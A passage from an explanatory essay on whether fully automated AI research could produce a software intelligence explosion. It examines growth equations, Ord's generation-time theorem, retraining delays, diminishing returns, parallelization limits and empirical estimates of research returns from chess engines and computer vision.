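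Davidson's rough estimate is that each doubling in the quality of algorithms produces two doublings in research labour. He reads the evidence as showing that doubling training compute doubles an AI system's output per unit of computing power once or twice. Better algorithms have the same effect as more training compute, and they also let systems run on less computing power.

If *A* stands for the quality of algorithms, labour rises with *A*² and the exponent in the growth equation becomes 1 + 2λ − β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.75, the values that gave slowing progress in the table, the exponent is 1.45 and each doubling takes 0.73 times as long as the last. The rate of fishing-out that prevents an explosion when only the number of copies grows would therefore allow one if the researchers also became more capable at the rate Davidson suggests.

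Growth that diverges on one measure can also be a modest, finite improvement on another. Ord gives the example of the mean time between a system's failures, which becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes, even though its share of correct answers only rises to 100%.

For the same reason, an *r* of 1 is the threshold only if *A* measures research labour per unit of computing power. Epoch AI notes that its image-recognition data measure training efficiency, and its data on reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, measure how much experience a system needs. Neither is quite what the equation requires. If a measure of software doubles twice whenever research labour per chip doubles once, an estimate based on it would give an *r* twice as high as one based on labour per chip, and the threshold would be 2. If Davidson is right that one doubling in algorithms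 brings two doublings in labour, the threshold for an *r* based on algorithms alone is 0.5.

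## How does the time each round takes limit acceleration?

The growth equation reaches infinity at a finite date because every gain immediately speeds up further growth. Some older models of machines that improve machines explicitly include the time between gains. In Yudkowsky's 1996 argument, for example, computing speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, then after another six months, and so on, becoming infinite after four years.

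Ord presents the same series as a toy version of a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) starts from the cost of computing, which then halved about every four years. It assumes that the rate of decline is proportional to the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines. Once machines have doubled the size of that community, costs halve every two years. A fixed yearly budget then buys more machines each year, which makes costs fall faster still.

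The date of the infinity depends on the budget. If one year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, the infinity comes after about 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it comes after about 11 years, and with a hundredth after about 21.5. Solomonoff thought the infinity meant that the equations break down near that point, but he still expected at least hundredfold growth within the 11 years. He considered the model's most vulnerable assumption to be that costs would keep falling, since they had done so only because radically new technologies, such as transistors and integrated circuits, kept arriving.

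In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec found that growth is only exponential if computing power rises in proportion to accumulated knowledge, but becomes infinite at a finite date if computing power rises with the square of knowledge.

Suppose the first generation of machines needs a year to design its successor. If the *n*th generation works *n*² times as fast as the first, the rounds take 1, ¼, 1/9, … years, and infinitely many rounds take less than 1.65 years in total. If it works only *n* times as fast, the rounds take 1, ½, ⅓, … years. A thousand rounds then take about 7.5 years and a million take about 14.4, and the total grows without limit as more rounds are added.

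### Improvement comes in rounds

An improvement can speed up further research only after an AI system has found it and someone or something has built it into the next system. Ord compares this with feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone. These steps are short enough for a continuous equation to describe the growth well, but a step in AI research can take months or years.

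To include the steps, let *A*ₙ be the level of capability after *n* rounds, and let *f* give the gain from one round:

*A*ₙ₊₁ = *A*ₙ + *f*(*A*ₙ)

Suppose each round takes a year and adds *A*² to the level *A*. The continuous version, d*A*/d*t* = *A*², goes from 1 to infinity in one year. In yearly rounds, the level goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is far faster than exponential growth, but the level is finite at every date. A larger gain per round can't change that, because a finite number of finite gains has a finite total.

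Rounds also make a large difference when feedback is gentler. The table uses the earlier example, where λ is 0.6, β is 0.5 and *r* is 1.2. With instant feedback, the first doubling takes one month. In the other two columns, the system available at the start of a round determines the rate of progress for the whole round.

| Month | Instant feedback | One-month rounds | Three-month rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
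| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 9.4 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 170 | 31 | 9.8 |
| 9 | 10,200 | 250 | 34 |
| 12 | 12 million | 2,900 | 130 |
| 15 | Infinite | 52,000 | 570 |

With three-month rounds, software is about 570 times better at a point when the continuous equation has already reached infinity. An *r* above 1 still brings acceleration, since the first round multiplies the level by 3.0 and the fifth by 4.3. But the date of the asymptote is a poor guide to how far software will have come by then.

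This result also holds when progress is continuous. Ord considers an equation in which the speed of progress depends on the level of capability some time earlier. If that delay is fixed, growth can be super-exponential but cannot become infinite in a finite time.

### What singular growth requires

Ord calls the time needed to go once round the loop the *generation time*. If it never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds can happen by any given date. Singular growth therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero, and to do so quickly. Ord's theorem gives two conditions, both of which have to hold:

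- The generation times *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … add up to a finite total. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.
- The gains in capability add up to infinity.

Both conditions are necessary. If the first fails, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date. If the second fails, capability stays below some limit even after infinitely many rounds. Together they are sufficient, because infinitely many rounds then finish, and capability passes every level, by a fixed date.

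Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. Ord shows this with two extreme cases. In one, the *n*th round takes 1/*n* years and multiplies *A* by 2 to the power *A*. The gains are enormous, but there is no asymptote because the times add up to infinity. In the other, the *n*th round takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. The gains are small and shrinking, but growth is still singular because the times add up to about 101 years while the gains add up to infinity.

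The asymptote is a poor guide to which process is faster in practice. If both start at 1, each completes four rounds in a little over two years. By then the singular process has reached about 3.1, and the other has reached a number with 620 digits.

Generation time is also different from doubling time. In the yearly example that runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, the average doubling time is 12 months in the first round, then 7.6, 4.3 and 2.2. It keeps falling towards zero even though every round takes a year. A falling doubling time therefore indicates super-exponential growth, but it doesn't prove that an asymptote lies ahead.

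The theorem also avoids part of Chalmers's problem about scales. If capability grows without limit on one scale, it also does so on a logarithmic version of that scale, so choosing between them doesn't affect whether there is an asymptote. The choice can, however, affect whether growth counts as super-exponential.

### Faster than exponential, without an asymptote

In the power-law equation, all super-exponential growth is singular. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of power laws, using another growth law:

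d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*

Here the logarithm of *A* grows exponentially. If *A* rises from 10 to 100 in some period, it reaches 10,000 after a second period of the same length and 100 million after a third. The doubling time halves with each period, but *A* never becomes infinite in a finite time.

Moravec had found almost the same law in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) while looking for the point at which a singularity first appears. Squaring the logarithmic factor produced a singularity. Multiplying the law by the logarithm of a logarithm instead sped up growth but did not produce one.

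Ord suggests how such a law could arise. Suppose *A* AI researchers learn from one another, so that each one's productivity rises slowly with their number, in proportion to log *A*. Their combined output is then proportional to *A* log *A*. But Ord admits that duplicated work or harder problems could easily upset this balance. Among continuous equations, the range between exponential and singular growth is narrow.

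Once rounds take time, that zone becomes much wider. If each round takes a fixed time, growth is faster than exponential but finite at every date whenever the gain per round rises more than in proportion to *A*. Ord's example is a system that improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continued for a year, the system would be about 310 times as good as at the start.

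### How long is a round in AI research?

The time each round takes depends on which part of an AI system changes. According to Ord, it ranges from seconds for a better scaffold to decades for a successor to today's most advanced method of printing chips. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. Pretraining, the long first phase of training in which a language model acquires most of its abilities from large amounts of text, falls between these extremes.

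Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that a leading system took about three months to train and that leading models came out one to two years apart. Training therefore took up only part of each round. Researchers can also keep improving the software while a model trains.

A round can be shortened by improving an existing pretrained model instead of pretraining a new one. In its report on automating AI R&D, Forethought points to better scaffolds, better prompts and post-training, the usually shorter phase that follows pretraining and develops particular skills or behaviour. It cites an analysis in which single innovations of this kind often improved performance in a particular domain as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase.

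It is less clear that such gains can continue over many rounds. Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly if the rest of the system stays the same. An agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold may improve for a while, but its underlying model stays the same. Post-training may also not stay short, since Forethought saw signs in 2025 that it was becoming longer and more central to what models can do.

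The other way is to make training faster. In Forethought's example, a company whose training run takes two months achieves a thirtyfold gain in training efficiency. It could use a factor of 3 to finish sooner and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more capable system. The length of a run is partly an economic choice, and rapid progress would favour short runs because a model that took months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay a software intelligence explosion rather than prevent it.

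Forethought argues that training runs could eventually approach zero duration as long as each is somewhat shorter than the last. Ord's theorem shows that this isn't enough for singular growth. Runs of 60, 45, 37.5, … days keep getting shorter but never drop below 30. Cutting each run to a third of the previous one's length would meet the theorem's condition, since all the runs together would take only three months. But the tenth run would then last about four minutes, and training efficiency would have risen 20-trillion-fold if every step repeated Forethought's example. Forethought doesn't claim that anyone could repeat it so often. It also concedes that ever shorter runs may be incompatible with keeping *r* high enough, because an efficiency gain used to shorten runs isn't available to improve capability.

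### How much delay does training cause?

Tom Davidson's research note for Forethought estimates the delay from retraining in two ways. The first counts doublings of software. On his median assumptions, software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. For the whole loop to run twice as fast, training time also has to halve, which uses a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining slows the fastest scenarios most, because two doublings are needed when one would otherwise have been enough. The calculation assumes that developers can spread training over enough chips, and the delay could be much longer if they can't.

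The second is a simulation that starts when AI systems take over all AI research. Without retraining, each better algorithm takes effect immediately. With retraining, half the computing power goes to research and half to continuously training the system. The table gives the number of months until capability reaches infinity in the model.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, initial run of 30 days | Retraining, initial run of 100 days |
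|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the process take about three times as long if the initial training run lasts 100 days, and roughly twice as long if it lasts 30. Part of the slowdown comes from research getting only half of the chips. The 20% estimate is lower because it assumes gradual automation, so companies have already shortened their training runs by the time AI does all the research. The simulation fits sudden automation better.

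Even the columns with retraining end in infinity, because the model has no minimum delay. Training is continuous, and each bit of it immediately makes the AI workforce more productive. By Ord's argument, any fixed minimum delay, even one day, would remove the infinity. The simulation is therefore more useful for comparing the early part of an explosion with and without retraining than for dating its end.

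### What a minimum generation time leaves possible

Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time each round takes can get arbitrarily close to zero, though he gives no figure for the minimum. Once rounds stop getting shorter, growth becomes linear if each round adds a fixed amount. If each round adds a fixed percentage, growth becomes exponential, which Ord finds quite plausible. Growth stays super-exponential if the percentage itself keeps rising.

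In the middle case, an intelligence explosion would be a temporary phase. Progress would begin at the pace of human research and accelerate as automation shortened the rounds. Capability would then grow exponentially at a steady rate, much faster than under human research, until it neared whatever ceiling it has.

Shortening the rounds could still greatly increase the pace, even if they eventually stop getting shorter. Suppose each round improves AI by 10%. With three-month rounds, capability grows by 46% a year. If automation cuts rounds to one week and they stay that length, capability grows about 142-fold a year.

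Progress could also become hard to manage even if it didn't keep accelerating. Ord points out that if AI just made research ten times as fast, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade.

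## Why might each improvement be harder to find than the last?

The gain from a round of AI research, however long it takes, depends on how much work the next improvement needs. That work can increase for three reasons. Researchers use up the easy ideas, leaving harder ones. AI systems become more complex, so it takes longer to understand them and to change one part without breaking another. And when many researchers work at once, they repeat one another's results or have to wait for them.

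Progress uses up ideas and makes systems more complex, which would slow down even a researcher who worked alone. Crowding depends instead on how many researchers there are. A company that acquired a million AI researchers overnight would suffer from crowding immediately, before any of its research problems had become harder.

### How much research effort progress takes

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured how much research it takes to keep a technology growing. Jones is the economist whose growth equation includes the fishing-out of ideas. The team divided a technology's percentage growth by the number of researchers working on it, and called the result research productivity. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing R&D spending by the wage of highly skilled workers. If spending doubles while that wage rises by half, the number of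 researchers has risen by a third.

The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The industry kept up roughly this pace from 1971 to 2014, but its research effort rose 18-fold. Percentage growth per researcher therefore fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level, a decline of nearly 7% a year.

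Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in research productivity for crop yields and new drugs. New products could keep up the overall rate even if productivity falls within each old product, so they also examined individual firms and the whole US economy, and found declines there too. Research effort in the economy has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth has slowed. They estimate that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

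Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an earlier draft, objects to measuring progress in percentages. By its figures, chip density has doubled 25 times since 1970, a rise of about 32-million-fold, while the number of researchers has risen 25-fold, so each researcher now adds over a million times as many transistors to a chip as in 1970. Both measures are correct, but percentages are better for studying an intelligence explosion, because a 30% gain in software efficiency lets the same chips run 30% more AI researchers, however efficient the software was before.

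The 18-fold figure also doesn't separate harder problems from crowding among researchers. If extra researchers never get in one another's way, chip research became 18 times as hard. But if twice as many researchers do only about 1.5 times as much work, the rate of duplication used in earlier examples, then 18 times as many do about 5.7 times as much. In that case, the problems themselves became only about 5.7 times as hard, and crowding accounts for the rest of the increase.

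### Falling productivity on both sides of the threshold

Even if research productivity in a field falls steeply, research could still accelerate if its results fed back into the research workforce. This depends on whether each doubling of technology increases research capacity by more than it increases the difficulty of research. Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply very different results for chips and for the economy. The last row of the table is derived from their fishing-out figures, which assume no duplication of research.

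| | Chip density, 1971–2014 | US economy, since the 1930s |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in research effort | 18-fold | 23-fold |
| Fall in research productivity | 18-fold | 41-fold |
| Effort needed for the same percentage growth after technology doubles | 1.15 times as much | 8.6 times as much |

Research productivity fell in both cases, but chip density doubled more than 20 times in 43 years, so each doubling made further progress only slightly harder. If each doubling of density had also doubled the number of chip researchers, the industry would have had far more than the extra 15% it needed to keep progress steady, and progress would have accelerated. In the economy as a whole, doubling the number of researchers would have fallen well short of the 8.6-fold increase needed, and progress would still have slowed.

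Neither feedback existed, because better chips didn't automatically increase the number of engineers. Chip density also doesn't measure research labour, and companies needed ever more expensive factories to raise it. The figures therefore can't show that an explosion in chip design was possible, but they do show that falling research productivity alone isn't enough to tell which side of the threshold a field is on.

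### The complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that growing complexity would slow progress towards human-level AI. They called this the *complexity brake*. They were disputing the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity by 2045. *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), a blog post about the dispute, quotes Kurzweil's earlier estimate that the 21st century would see about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate when the century began.

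AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out Allen and Greaves's argument, which starts from the premise that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. Developers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, finding a way to duplicate brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. Science would have to speed up massively to understand the brain in enough detail by 2045. Allen and Greaves expected it to slow down instead, because the more closely researchers looked at the brain, the more variation they found between its parts, and they needed more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to describe it.

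Kurzweil's main reply to Allen, in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), was that the brain's design has to fit into the genome, which he estimated at about 50 million bytes after compression, with roughly half of that relevant to the brain. He concluded that most of the brain's apparent variety must come from repeating a limited number of patterns. He also argued that reproducing what an organ does doesn't require modelling every part of every cell.

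The size of the genome limits how much information it takes to grow a brain, but not how hard it is to work out what the grown brain is doing. A short set of instructions can produce something very difficult to analyse. The same is true of language models, which developers built by the third of Allen and Greaves's routes, without a detailed theory of the brain. The program that trains such a model is small compared with the model itself, which may contain trillions of learned numbers that nobody chose individually. Developers can often improve the training program without understanding those numbers.

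The complexity brake applies most strongly to improvements that require understanding. A researcher can make progress without understanding by trying a hundred changes to a training program and keeping the best one. But finding out why a model fails at some task may require understanding, and larger models can make the reason harder to find. How much the brake slows AI research depends on how far trial and error can replace explanation.

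Intricacy also means that researchers need more training. The economist Benjamin Jones, in *The Burden of Knowledge and the Death of the Renaissance Man* (2009), found that inventors were making their first inventions later in life, specialising more and working in larger teams. He attributed this to each generation having more to learn before it can contribute. AI systems that do research would escape much of this burden, because developers can copy a trained system.

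### S-curves and new approaches

Even if rising difficulty stalls one approach, another may take over. Many technologies follow an S-curve. They improve slowly while engineers work out the basics, then rapidly, then slowly again as they near the limit of what the approach allows. Kurzweil argued in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that computing had kept growing exponentially through a series of such curves, as electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, then to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

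Suppose each approach brings a hundredfold improvement before it levels off, so that three in a row bring a millionfold improvement. If a new approach becomes available every ten years, growth over the whole period is roughly exponential, although it speeds up and slows down within each decade. If the gaps between approaches shrink from ten years to five and then to two and a half, growth accelerates.

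Computing has shown that a series of S-curves can sustain growth for a century, but this doesn't show that the next approach will arrive on time. Solomonoff thought the assumption that it would was the most vulnerable one in his own model. It is also hard to predict when a curve will level off, because the first half of an S-curve looks much like exponential growth. A software intelligence explosion could therefore start while one approach is improving quickly, then stall when it levels off unless AI researchers have found a successor by then. Finding a successor may require a different kind of ability from refining an existing method, so high returns on refinements are weak evidence that researchers will find one.

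### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* uses falling research productivity as part of a wider case against an intelligence explosion. He argues that sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence is an extraordinary claim, so its defenders need strong evidence. He points instead to evidence that ideas get harder to find, as in the chip industry, and that exponential increases in computing power have tended to bring only linear improvements in performance in fields such as chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding. He concludes that self-improving AI should face the same diminishing returns, as well as bottlenecks and physical limits.

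This is a strong objection to Chalmers, who supported his proportionality premise with little more than a comparison between Turing and an average person. It is a weaker objection to models that already weigh rising difficulty against the growth of research capacity. The chip industry provides little support for Thorstad's objection, since each doubling of chip density made further progress only slightly harder.

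In reply, Chan and colleagues accept that research has become harder in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, and that additional researchers duplicate work. They still think diminishing returns probably wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion, because existing estimates for AI suggest that research labour would grow fast enough after full automation to offset them. But they say this conclusion relies on limited data and stylised assumptions. Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is hard to dismiss when the data cover far fewer doublings than an explosion would need.

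As with Yudkowsky's chess ratings, Thorstad's point about linear performance depends on how much each step helps research. *TasteVal* (2026) provides some evidence by comparing AI systems with human experts at *research taste*, the ability to choose experiments that lead to progress. It relates the results to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI capability. On its recent trend, each 4.6-point rise in the index doubles the research progress produced by a given amount of experimental computing power, so a linear rise in the index corresponds to exponential growth in that progress.

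In the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress, improvements in research taste alone were enough for accelerating progress in 51% of simulations under an earlier assumption of about 8 points per doubling. With this result of 4.6 points, the share rises to 88%. *TasteVal* describes these results as naive extrapolations rather than forecasts, and they depend on the trend continuing and on assumptions about parts of research taste that the paper didn't measure.

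### The evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky used human evolution to argue that returns on intelligence needn't diminish sharply. The human and chimpanzee lines split some six or seven million years ago, a short time compared with the hundreds of millions of years that animals have had brains. Since then, human brains have grown to three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and humans can do vastly more than chimpanzees.

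Natural selection had no foresight and didn't become more intelligent as it produced more intelligent animals. If each further step in intelligence had required exponentially more searching, progress would have become extremely slow long before humans appeared. Selection also favours a larger brain only while its benefits outweigh its disadvantages, and the human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. Yudkowsky therefore concluded that the benefits of more brain tissue and better brain design continued to outweigh the disadvantages throughout the evolution leading to humans.

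In the growth equation, evolution is like a research team of fixed size. If such a team doesn't slow down, its problems aren't getting much harder. On the same problems, researchers who became more capable would speed up, and they could do so even if the problems got moderately harder.

But the benefits in this argument are to survival and reproduction. An animal that is only slightly better than its rivals at winning allies or mates may leave many more descendants. Selection could then keep favouring larger brains even if each enlargement added less ability than the last. Brain size also doesn't explain the whole difference between humans and chimpanzees. People accumulate knowledge through language and teaching, and an isolated human starting from nothing would invent very little.

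The evidence from evolution also stops at the human level, while an explosion would take place mostly above it. Evolution is a good argument against the claim that intelligence always gets exponentially harder to improve, but it is much weaker evidence about how quickly returns diminish when researchers already as capable as people are improving neural networks.

### A larger and more capable workforce

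Rising difficulty matters less if the research workforce grows quickly. The chip industry took more than four decades to increase its research workforce 18-fold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that the number of artificial researchers could grow by the same factor in a little over a year at the same cost, because it estimates that effective compute is growing about tenfold a year. The paper notes that the tenfold estimate is somewhat too high, because part of the growth comes from spending more on hardware.

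Chan and colleagues note that the number of US researchers took seven decades to grow 100-fold. They estimate that after full automation, the AI workforce would grow that much in months or years, even if efficiency gains continued at their present pace.

Both comparisons cover only one of two effects, since improvements that enlarge the workforce also use up ideas. Suppose AI software improves 18-fold and supplies 18 times as many researchers. If AI research gets harder at the same rate per doubling as chip research, maintaining the percentage growth rate takes only 1.8 times as many researchers, so 18 times as many is far more than enough. If it gets harder as quickly as innovation in the US economy, maintaining that rate takes nearly 8,000 times as many, so 18 times is far too few. The workforce's growth rate therefore can't settle the question without a measurement of how quickly AI research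 itself gets harder.

It also matters whether the new researchers are better than the old ones or just more numerous. *Does AI speed up research?* illustrates this with a person and a robot picking apples. The robot is cheaper but reaches only the low branches. Each has picked four apples, but sending in more robots won't help once the low branches are bare. The post estimates that, as of March 2026, AI agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of a professional's work. Running an agent twice didn't produce two weeks' worth, because the second run's gains didn't simply add to the first's.

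The post concludes from this that AI systems lack the taste to find groundbreaking ideas, and expresses doubt that they can automate research. That conclusion applies to agents whose ability to find ideas is fixed. If the next generation is more capable, ideas that were out of reach become easy to find, and the rate of progress depends on how quickly that ability improves. A feedback loop that only multiplies copies of the same system would run out of accessible ideas sooner than the power-law equation implies, but one that also produces more capable researchers could continue.

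### Can millions of researchers work at once?

The growth equation accounts for duplicated work, but it puts no limit on how much a larger workforce can speed up research. If doubling the number of researchers makes research 1.5 times as fast, then multiplying the number by 100,000 makes it about 1,000 times as fast. Under the equation, they would complete a year's progress in less than nine hours, even if some of the experiments they needed took a week.

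Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible. The paper gives the example of a team trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No matter how many of today's engineers join, the team can't do it in ten minutes, because it has to find possible improvements, install them, test them and probably repeat the process several times.

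Trammell's model adds *parallelization technology*, which is whatever lets researchers divide up work, do it at the same time and combine the results. One example would be an accurate simulator of the factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once. Another is software that coordinates teams of AI agents, such as Anthropic's system. The amount of useful research depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology. Trammell thinks researchers have usually been scarcer, but an explosion in their number could make the technology the scarcer of the two.

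The ceiling isn't a fixed law of nature, because better tools can raise it. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual growth equation still holds.
- If it improves more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still occurs but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without setting off continuing acceleration.

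The table gives figures for these cases, using the earlier example with an *r* of 1.2. Each doubling of software doubles the number of AI researchers, but the ceiling may keep some of them from being useful. The first doubling takes one month, and the ceiling applies from the start.

| Growth in usable researchers per software doubling | Second doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.93 months | 0.54 months |
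| 1.9-fold | 0.96 months | 0.71 months |
| 1.78-fold | 1 month | 1 month |
| 1.5-fold | 1.11 months | 2.5 months |

A small shortfall has a large effect here because the example is only slightly above the threshold. When usable researchers grow 1.9-fold rather than 2-fold, the equation diverges after about 26 months instead of 15. At 1.78-fold, the extra researchers exactly offset the rising difficulty, and with any less growth, progress slows. A field with a much higher *r* could lose more of its potential workforce and still accelerate.

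An *r* above 1 is therefore necessary for an explosion in Trammell's model, but no longer sufficient. Estimates from past research can't provide the other quantity needed, because the number of researchers grew too slowly in that period for the ceiling to matter much.

AI research has two features that could make the ceiling important. One is that experiments have *serial depth*, meaning that some computations can't start until others have finished. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but shortening each one takes faster chips or better methods. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that many problems, including mathematical reasoning and the simulation of physical systems, depend on sequences of steps that can't be run efficiently in parallel.

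Trying every possibility at once would not avoid this difficulty. Trammell points out that a model with 10 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings even if each parameter can take only two values. Just storing them all with present technology would require a structure so large that light couldn't cross it in the age of the universe.

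The other feature is that a million researchers are useful only if they come up with different plans, learn from one another's results and combine their work. AIs have an advantage over people because they can share code and experiment logs directly. Trammell therefore expects that replacing people with AI could bring a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can work together. Once the workforce reaches that new limit, though, further acceleration again depends on raising it.

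Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together. A team of present AI systems thinks much more alike than a human team of the same size, but he expects that developers could eventually train more varied teams.

He proposes an experiment to measure how far research can be run in parallel. Experimenters would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model called NanoGPT more efficiently, and measure how much each group achieves in a fixed time. Every group would have to start from the same version of the program, so that the effects of crowding aren't confused with those of ideas running out. Experimenters could then repeat the test with better coordination software to measure how quickly investment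 in such tools raises the number of agents that can work usefully at once.

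## Are the measured returns to AI research high enough?

Fully automated AI research would accelerate if *r*, the returns to research effort, is above 1, ignoring limits on parallel work. Most central estimates of *r* for software, all based on human research, lie between 0.8 and 2. These are close enough to 1 that the choice of data and method can change whether the estimate for a field is above or below it.

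### Two ways to estimate *r*

The quick method divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. The result equals *r* (λ/β) if efficiency and input have both grown exponentially for long enough.

For computer vision, *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) starts from an estimate that the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved every 9 months between 2012 and 2022. Its figures imply that the number of people publishing on the subject doubled about every 13 months. Dividing 13 by 9 gives an *r* of about 1.4, meaning that efficiency doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled.

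A field can have a high *r* without improving quickly if its research effort grows slowly enough. SAT solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, took two years to double in efficiency. The quick method still gives them an *r* of about 4.2, because the number of people working on them doubled only about every eight years.

The quick method fails when research input hasn't grown steadily for long. Suppose a young software project runs the same number of tests every year. Its input has a growth rate of zero, and dividing by that gives an infinite *r*, even if every improvement is harder to find than the last. But the project's *cumulative* input still grows, doubling in the second year and again by the end of the fourth.

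A more careful method fits the growth equation to a series of measurements. Integrating the equation between two dates gives:

*A*₂^β − *A*₁^β = β · δ · (the total of *L*^λ over the time between them)

Each pair of measurements of *A* gives one such equation. There are three unknowns (β, λ and δ), so a fit needs at least four measurements, and many more if the data fluctuate. Even a long series may not separate β from λ, because if research and technology grow in step, a strong effect of research combined with steep fishing-out looks the same as a weak effect combined with mild fishing-out.

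Erdil and colleagues ran into this problem with the US economy. They refitted the series that Bloom and colleagues had used, with 66 yearly observations from 1948 to 2014. Research input and productivity had a correlation of 0.974, so the data were about as informative for separating the two exponents as three independent observations would be. They estimated *r* at about 0.25, not far from the 0.32 implied by Bloom and colleagues' figures. But they couldn't rule out that λ is zero, in which case the measured research would have had no effect on productivity. The claim that ideas are getting harder to find across the US economy therefore partly rests on assuming that this research drove the growth.

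### Computer chess

The best data on software come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers estimate how much each update adds to its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. They also know how much the rating rises when the program gets more time to compute. Erdil and colleagues used both figures to express each update as a gain in efficiency, counting about 99 rating points as one doubling. They measured research input by the number of tests of proposed changes the project completed each day.

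Between 2013 and 2024, the efficiency of the chess engine Stockfish grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so the quick method gives an *r* of 2.4, far above the threshold. Fitting the growth equation to 255 measurements gives 0.83, slightly below it.

The fitted exponents are 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β. Doubling the number of tests made progress about 1.3 times as fast, and each doubling of efficiency made the next percentage gain about 1.4 times as hard. The standard error of *r* is 0.15, so the estimate is little more than one standard error below the threshold of 1, and the data don't exclude a value above it.

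Unlike the economic data, the chess data contain evidence that research input matters. If testing had no effect, a fit this good would be unlikely (*p* = 0.004). Erdil and colleagues also fitted the equation to the first 80% of the data and checked it against the rest. The equation gave those later data about 16 times the probability that a version without research input did. They still call the evidence weak, because developers may run more tests when a line of work looks promising. Testing would then be partly a result of expected progress, and Erdil and colleagues found no way to correct for this.

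Stockfish's progress also includes a large jump in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions. The researchers had to use a statistical model that allows for occasional jumps, but their simulations still rarely produced one that large. A model fitted only to data from before 2020 would have given little warning of it.

Epoch AI gives the chess estimate more weight than its estimates for other software because the data are much better. But a test mostly uses computing power, so the estimate is better evidence of what extra experiments would achieve than of what extra researchers would.

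### Fields with a single growth rate

No comparable series exists for most software. For computer vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming (a method for finding the best use of limited resources), Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over a period of years. They measured research input by counting the people who had published papers on each subject, using OpenAlex, a database of publications.

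One observation can't determine three unknowns, so the estimate relies on Bayesian inference. It starts from a very broad range of possible values, then gives more weight to those that make the observed rate of progress likely. Before the update, the 90% range for *r* ran from 0.027 to 37.5, with a median of 1. For computer vision, a single observation narrowed it to between 0.82 and 2.42, with a median of 1.44.

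Some of that precision comes from the assumptions. The starting values are based on steady exponential growth being typical, so unusually slow progress tends to count as a sign of diminishing returns. With one observation, nobody can check whether the growth equation fits the field.

The separate exponents are also implausible. In all four fields the median for λ is above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research. It should less than double the pace, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The ratio of the exponents may still be roughly right, but these data can't show how sharply progress would accelerate, because that depends on λ as well as *r*.

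### Estimates for AI software

In Forethought's report on automating AI R&D, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson took the vision estimate as one starting point and adjusted it by judgement. Better post-training and techniques that let a finished model run faster both multiply the gains from better training algorithms, which Eth and Davidson thought could raise *r* by up to a factor of two. New capabilities that efficiency measures miss could plausibly raise it by another factor of two. Their best guess was an *r* of about 1 to 4.

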